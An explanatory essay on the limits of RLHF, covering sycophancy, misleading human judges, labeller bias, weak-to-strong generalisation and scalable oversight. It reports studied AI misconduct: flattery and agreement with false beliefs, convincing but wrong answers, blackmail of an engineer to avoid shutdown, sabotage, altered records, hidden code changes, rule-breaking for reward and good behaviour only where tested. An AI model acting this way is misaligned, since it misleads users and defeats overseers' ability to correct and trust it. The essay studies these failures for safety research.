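Suppose the reference model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time. Every answer that corrects the belief scores 1. Of the answers that agree with it, 90% score 0 and 10% are charming enough to score 2. With β at 1, ideal training reduces agreement to 13%. With β at 0.25, it raises agreement to 58%, and nearly all of those answers are the charming kind. A developer who tested the model only after light training would think that RLHF was reducing its sycophancy.

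Shapira and colleagues also trace the rewards back to the labellers. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule, the average reward gap has the same sign as the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one. This average can be negative even when a majority favours agreement in most pairs, because a few falsehoods that nearly everyone recognises can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. For example, if labellers favour the agreeing answer by 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, the average is −0.28, and the reward model will on average favour correction.

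The theorems assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so the researchers also tested real reward models. The prompts were factual questions with a false belief added. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, best-of-n sampling made an SFT model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT version.

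Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages. In the example with β at 0.25, that is 0.43 points, which brings agreement back from 58% to 20%. Agreement would go no lower, because the penalty is meant only to stop training from making the model worse. They did not train a model this way, though Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement reduces sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. The method also requires a reliable way to recognise agreement, and the policy may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

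Labellers might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since people tend to agree with themselves. They haven't tested this, but many products collect feedback this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

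The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed, which weakens the case as evidence about thumbs-up ratings.

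The update is better evidence about testing. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it. If a developer uses human approval both to train a model and to check the result, both steps can fail in the same way. Casper and colleagues had described this weakness two years earlier.

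OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

### Approval without correctness

An answer can also win approval because people can't tell that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems, both of which have known right answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. For the reading questions, 35 people experienced in such work had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and they could see the passage and the model's argument. For the programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code.

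The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| | Reading, specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
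|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were correct hardly more often than before. With the specific reward model, people judging the reading answers did worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazy.

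Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the bad answers from the models' internal activity. Their method had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but here it did little better than guessing. Rewarding models for true correctness improved their answers, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the experiment caused much of the effect. The code cut the reading passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward models did not receive the passages. Because the policy could not find the right answer and the reward model could not identify it, training could only reward arguments that sounded good.

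Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy was barely better than guessing, so access to the text accounted for most of the difference.

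Chandna and colleagues' evidence also has gaps. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not ask people to judge the answers, so they haven't shown that the improved model would mislead people less. Wen told them that limiting the information was deliberate, because the human judges in earlier research had not seen whole passages either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the original paper doesn't mention the cuts to the passages.

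The human results still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where developers try to give both models the information they need. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the experiment mixed a tractable problem (missing information) with a fundamental one (people can be misled). Chandna and colleagues accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. They think the danger is greater when the approval comes from users, as with GPT-4o, than from paid annotators.

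### Forty contractors and everyone else

Labellers can also disagree without either making an error, because people often want different things. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, which could happen in very different ways. Two contractors would agree that often if the group split 84% to 16% on every pair of answers, or if it was unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. The disagreement might be mostly carelessness in the first case and a real division of opinion in the second. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so it is hard to tell from their data where people were divided.

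A single reward model treats disagreement among raters as noise, so heavy training can make the policy give the majority's answer almost every time, even if the minority cares far more about the question. Casper and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation that may disadvantage under-represented groups.

The reward also reflects the majority preference of a particular group. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of their contractors. OpenAI chose these contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, and wrote the instructions they worked from. Roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were between 25 and 34. The prompts came from customers on a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. These customers' interests could differ from those of their users, for example if a company wanted people to spend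 as long as possible on its platform. Casper and colleagues cite two studies that found ChatGPT models more politically biased after RLHF, but the cause is unclear.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. They also propose models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, but acknowledge that someone would still have to choose which groups to include and that no model can match everyone's preferences at once. Other researchers have designed reward models that represent each evaluator separately, or that combine their judgements by something other than majority rule. These methods need information about who made each judgement or some other part of its context, because Zhao and colleagues proved in 2016 that comparisons alone are not enough to recover the separate preferences of a mixed group.

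OpenAI reached a similar conclusion after the GPT-4o episode. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, the company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "a single default can't capture every preference." But fitting a model to each user's preferences could bring back the sycophancy OpenAI had apologised for. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people favour agreement most when they judge answers to their own prompts, a reward model trained on one person's ratings would learn that person's mistaken beliefs along with their taste in style and length.

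## Whether trained conduct holds where people did not judge

Labellers see only a small sample of what a model will do. A model that earns good ratings on that sample may have learned to behave well, or it may have learned something narrower that earns the same ratings, such as doing whatever the user asks in a pleasant style. To find out which, researchers have to test it on requests where behaving well and doing what the user asks lead to different answers.

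### Respectful on request

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a test of this kind on InstructGPT. They gave their models the openings of 5,000 sentences, spread evenly from harmless to very offensive. The models continued the sentences with no instruction, after a request to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and after a request for "maximally biased and offensive language". An automatic tool then scored how toxic each continuation was. The table shows the average scores of the largest models; higher scores are more toxic.

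| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about as toxic when given no instruction, and much more toxic when asked to be offensive. Human raters judged continuations of 1,729 of the openings, with and without the request for respect, and found the same pattern in those two conditions. When the instruction changed from respectful to offensive, GPT-3's toxicity score rose by 0.05, the SFT model's by 0.06 and InstructGPT's by 0.20. RLHF made the model more responsive to instructions about toxicity but did not make it less toxic by default.

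One would expect this result, because labellers put helpfulness first when they judged answers for training. If a customer asked for an insult, an answer that supplied one was more helpful than a refusal, so the reward model would learn to score it higher. This training does little to make a model more polite than the user wants.

Ouyang and colleagues said that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. They had allowed this deliberately, because a developer might, for example, want offensive text to train a filter that detects it, and because a model trained to refuse might also refuse harmless requests. Earlier in the project they had asked labellers to flag potentially harmful answers, but they stopped because labellers had to guess how customers would use the text.

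InstructGPT's obedience generalised well. It complied when asked to be respectful, though only about 0.4% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained an explicit instruction about safety. About 26% contained other explicit constraints, so InstructGPT had probably learned to follow constraints in general. The French story and the answer about code also suggest this.

A test of social bias shows how shallow this obedience could be. It used 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a name, for example calling either Carl or Jerome an especially hard worker. If p is the model's probability of choosing the first sentence in a pair, its uncertainty in bits is

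H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even-handed model would score 1, and a model that was certain of its choice would score 0. With no instruction, InstructGPT averaged 0.413, almost the same as GPT-3. Asking it to be respectful and unbiased should have raised the score, but lowered it to 0.243. Asking it to be offensive also lowered the score, to 0.205. Ouyang and colleagues think that instructions made the model more certain of its choices, whether or not they were stereotyped. The model wrote more politely when asked to be unbiased, but it did not treat the names more equally.

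### From conversations to actions

AI developers now use models as agents, which read files, send emails and operate software over many steps. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested models from several developers in fictional workplaces. The researchers gave each model a goal and removed every ethical way of achieving it. The models consistently did harm rather than fail, in some cases by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They tended to use ethical methods when any were available, and Anthropic knew of no case of such harm in real use. But the training that made these models well behaved in conversation had not reliably prevented harmful conduct when they acted as agents.

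Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had behaved this way. Nearly all of the models' training in good conduct had been ordinary RLHF on conversations that involved no software tools. This was enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for agents.

The researchers thought it unlikely that some part of the training had accidentally rewarded misconduct, because conduct improved during further reinforcement learning. They concluded that the training had not covered every situation, and that in unfamiliar ones the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction about badly behaved machines. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The name would matter less if the model had simply learned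 not to sabotage research, so part of what it had learned was how a character called Claude behaves.

*ClawSafety* (2026) describes a more encouraging result from Plaut's *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization*. Agents kept the effects of safety training when Plaut then trained them to be helpful. However, the balance between safety and helpfulness was different for agents than for chat models, so a developer can't assume that a good balance in conversation will carry over to agents.

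### Demonstrations that include reasons

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to correct Claude Sonnet 4's conduct. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional situations with an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows the results after further SFT on different demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
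|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every demonstration in the second row showed an AI resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test, yet misconduct fell by only a third. Choosing demonstrations by the scores of Anthropic's preference model, the reward model it used for RLHF, worked even less well. The researchers think this was because the preference model rated conduct in such situations inaccurately. If so, training a policy on that model's scores would not have solved the problem either.

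To get fuller reasoning, the researchers added an instruction when they generated the answers. One version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so Claude learned to give such answers without being told to. The AI had also resisted temptation in the earlier demonstrations, so only its explanations improved.

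The advice in the last row was much less like the test, because a user described an ethical dilemma and the model only suggested what to do, without acting or using tools. A model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment of conduct than models trained on situations like those in the test. But when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution Anthropic wrote for it, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

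Training on situations like those in the test can also give a developer false confidence. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such situations, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

These results complicate the idea that copying generalises poorly and feedback generalises well. In the table, SFT carried over best, although it had done little in the second row. A demonstration, unlike a comparison, can contain reasons, and a model that has learned those reasons may be able to apply them elsewhere. This fits the experiments with card games and mathematics, where SFT generalised much better when the demonstrations included working.

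The results do not clearly favour copying, though. Claude wrote the demonstrations, and Anthropic had already trained Claude with RLHF, so human judgements had shaped the answers the model copied. Kutasov and colleagues mention that reinforcement learning on the same prompts had similar effects, but give no figures. The rewriting step may also have improved the answers in ways unrelated to reasons.

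Varied material also helped reinforcement learning. The researchers took training conversations about harmful requests, wrote more varied background instructions for them and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. The model's conduct in the agent tests then improved faster, even though the users' requests were unchanged and the model still never had to act as an agent in training.

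In another experiment, further training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the training included no demonstrations of how to behave in such a test. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

All these measurements come from a limited set of invented situations, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from cheating if its training rewarded cheating. Despite the progress on blackmail, Anthropic found agents in later simulations altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

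Demonstrations can also teach things that no single action in them shows. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on records of agents at work, generated by a model instructed to behave badly. Models still learned misconduct from the records after the harmful actions were removed. The paper suggests that traces remained in the choice of words or the order of the agents' actions, but does not establish which. The fine-tuned models differed clearly in how they behaved as agents, but all got worse by similar amounts on four general safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the difference.

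### Good behaviour only where it is tested

Claude's sensitivity to its name suggests that one model can have several patterns of behaviour, and that the situation affects which one appears. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built small models with this property to see how reinforcement learning would change them.

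The researchers invented two characters, Alice and Bob, and labelled multiple-choice science questions A or B. Alice correctly answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions themselves are identical. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on 1,500 demonstrations, half from each character. After this supervised fine-tuning, the model began about half its answers as Alice and the rest as Bob.

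They then applied reinforcement learning using only questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model's accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on these questions, but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B, because it now nearly always answered as Alice. The model hadn't lost any knowledge of science. Training on B instead had the opposite effect, and they saw the same pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

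A simple model of the training explains the collapse. Suppose a language model behaves like character i with probability wᵢ, and character i earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training tasks. The overall average reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each probability depends on an adjustable score, and training changes that score at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

Characters that earn more than the average become more common, and those that earn less become rarer. The formula does not include how a character behaves outside the training tasks. A character that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only in training would earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour the first. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if the second is more common at the start, its lead grows, because the rate of change is also proportional to wᵢ.

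A larger version had six labels and 20 characters, each of which answered questions with three of the labels. After reinforcement learning on three labels, the model scored about 60% on those and zero on the other three. A developer might respond to such failures by regularly training on the newest tasks from real use. To test this, the researchers labelled questions with years and created characters that answered only questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on questions from 2025 made the 2025 character dominant, and further training on questions from 2026 made the 2026 character dominant. The model refused questions from 2027 throughout, so each round of training fixed only the latest failure.

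The researchers deliberately put these characters into the models, so the experiments can't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar. The reward also came from checking the answer, not from human judgement. But the experiments do show that a model's training score can rise while its behaviour elsewhere gets worse, even when the tasks require exactly the same ability. Human raters would miss this too if they judged only the questions labelled A.

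Misbehaviour that depends on context has also appeared in models without invented characters. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. One remedy is to give the bad answers an innocent explanation, for example by having the user ask for bad security advice to show a class. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide this broader misbehaviour until a prompt contains a particular cue.

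In one of its experiments, with about 5,000 prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the hidden misconduct disappeared when the model trained on answers it had written itself. The model misbehaved 0% of the time both in standard tests and with the cue. This is limited support for on-policy methods such as RLHF, because when the bad advice had no innocent explanation, training on the model's own answers did not reduce the wider misconduct and appeared to increase it.

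*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studies what happens when breaking a rule earns more reward. For example, a user might withdraw an agent's permission to use an outside service, then restore it for public data only. An agent that resumes its old routine could finish the task correctly but send private data to the service. Every task could be completed without breaking a rule, but during reinforcement learning agents often learned to break rules for more reward, even when only a minority of the training tasks rewarded doing so. The violations carried over to new tasks, and safe behaviour learned in training also carried over, including to new wording and changes in the agent's permissions. Reinforcement learning can therefore generalise both good and bad conduct, and the reward determines which the agent learns.

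### Work that people cannot judge

People could have judged all the conduct described so far if someone had shown it to them. With future models, they may not be able to judge some of the work, such as whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run. A model would then have to generalise from judgements of simpler work, or from judgements that are often wrong.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by using a small model in place of the human judge. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

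share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The supervisor is the small model, the student is the larger model trained on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is the larger model trained on correct labels. In an invented example, the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling 80%. A student that scored 70% would recover half the gap between them, while one that copied the supervisor exactly would score 60% and recover nothing.

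There is reason to expect some recovery, because the larger model already learned a great deal in its original training and the labels may only need to indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues tested this with base models from the GPT-4 family, which differed by up to a factor of 10 million in the computing power used to train them.

| Task | Typical share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | more than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
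| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size |
| Predicting people's choices between ChatGPT answers | about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Encouragingly, students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the results were weakest for reward modelling, on which RLHF depends. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models much more capable than people. They did not explain why the results differed between tasks.

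The students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. The researchers could improve the results by stopping training at the peak, but they needed the correct answers to find it.

One remedy was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. On the language tasks, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student and weakest supervisor. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were similar in size. For chess, several small steps worked better, with each model supervising a slightly larger one.

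Neither remedy solved the problem for reward models, and small steps brought no improvement. The student did better when it was first trained to write the answers in the comparison data, both good and bad, without labels showing which ones people preferred. This raised the share recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Combining it with stopping at the ideal moment brought the total to between 30% and 40%.

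Even these results may be too optimistic. A model trained on human writing is probably very good at predicting what a person would say, so it could learn human errors more easily than the students learned a small model's errors. Human errors, such as a preference for agreement, can also be consistent, which makes them easier to learn. The students' original training data contained people's correct answers to questions much like those in the tests, but no such answers exist for problems that nobody can solve.

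Burns and colleagues also measured only how accurately the reward models predicted choices, and did not train a policy against them. Over-optimisation occurs even with reward models trained on better labels, so a policy might exploit the errors that remained in these.

Later work has addressed parts of the problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on a student's performance that depend mainly on the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It also advises against training for too long on weak labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers cases where the test material differs from the training material. In its method, the student learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, and it usually gives the most weight to the best one without information about which is best.

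*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes ignoring weak labels that are likely to do harm. The method estimates whether the larger model can already answer a question correctly. If so, it trains the model on its own answer, and otherwise on the supervisor's. This depends on identifying which questions the model can answer, which is also why it is hard to write demonstrations that don't teach bluffing.

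### Better judges or better generalisation

Researchers can also try to improve people's judgements, rather than rely on a model to generalise beyond them. This is called scalable oversight. A second model might point out errors in an answer, or people might divide a task into parts small enough to check, as OpenAI did with its book summaries. Jan Leike has worked on both approaches. In 2018 he and colleagues at DeepMind proposed using models to help people judge harder tasks, and he later co-wrote the paper by Burns and colleagues, which contrasts the two approaches.

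Scalable oversight usually depends on some feature of the task, such as being easy to divide up or having answers that are easier to check than to produce. Where people can use such a feature, they get better labels and don't have to trust the model to correct their mistakes. Weak-to-strong methods don't need such a feature, but it is hard to know whether they have worked when nobody can check the result. Burns and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, recommends finding efficient ways to combine them, since each has limitations.

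RLHF can use better judgements from either approach, which is part of the case for having developed it. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on video clips, has called RLHF a "basic solution" that makes it easier to work on harder alignment problems, according to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about the survey by Casper and colleagues. Christiano expected simple versions to run into difficulties, because the consequences of an action are hard to judge and because a model could behave well until it could cause damage too quickly for anyone to stop it. But most proposals for addressing these difficulties also involve training a model on expensive human judgements. Researchers had to make that work first, and they would learn from a working system which of the predicted problems were real.

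Ouyang and colleagues, who include Christiano, make a similar argument. They admit that improving current models doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones, but they think it shows researchers what works and what doesn't.

Critics reply that RLHF mainly made AI products more useful and profitable, and so brought investment and dangerous capabilities sooner. They also worry that it hides problems, because a model trained on approval stops doing things that look bad but may keep doing harmful things that look fine. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the hidden problems, and that companies would have adopted RLHF soon anyway.

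Some of OpenAI's own evidence supports the critics on the commercial point. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. A company would benefit from such a method whether or not it cared about safety.

The disagreement also depends on how much RLHF adds to copying. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same impact if OpenAI had trained it only on well-written dialogues, because he attributes its success largely to the chat format, easy access and a better underlying model. Critics think good dialogues would have been much harder to produce for every situation, and copying them would have given OpenAI less control over what the chatbot said. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the SFT model gives the critics some support, but the two models' training also differed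 in other ways, and the win rate doesn't measure what attracted people to ChatGPT.

If Christiano is right about copying, avoiding RLHF would have delayed AI products very little. The case for RLHF as safety research would then depend on whether experience with it leads to methods that still work when people can't judge the answers.
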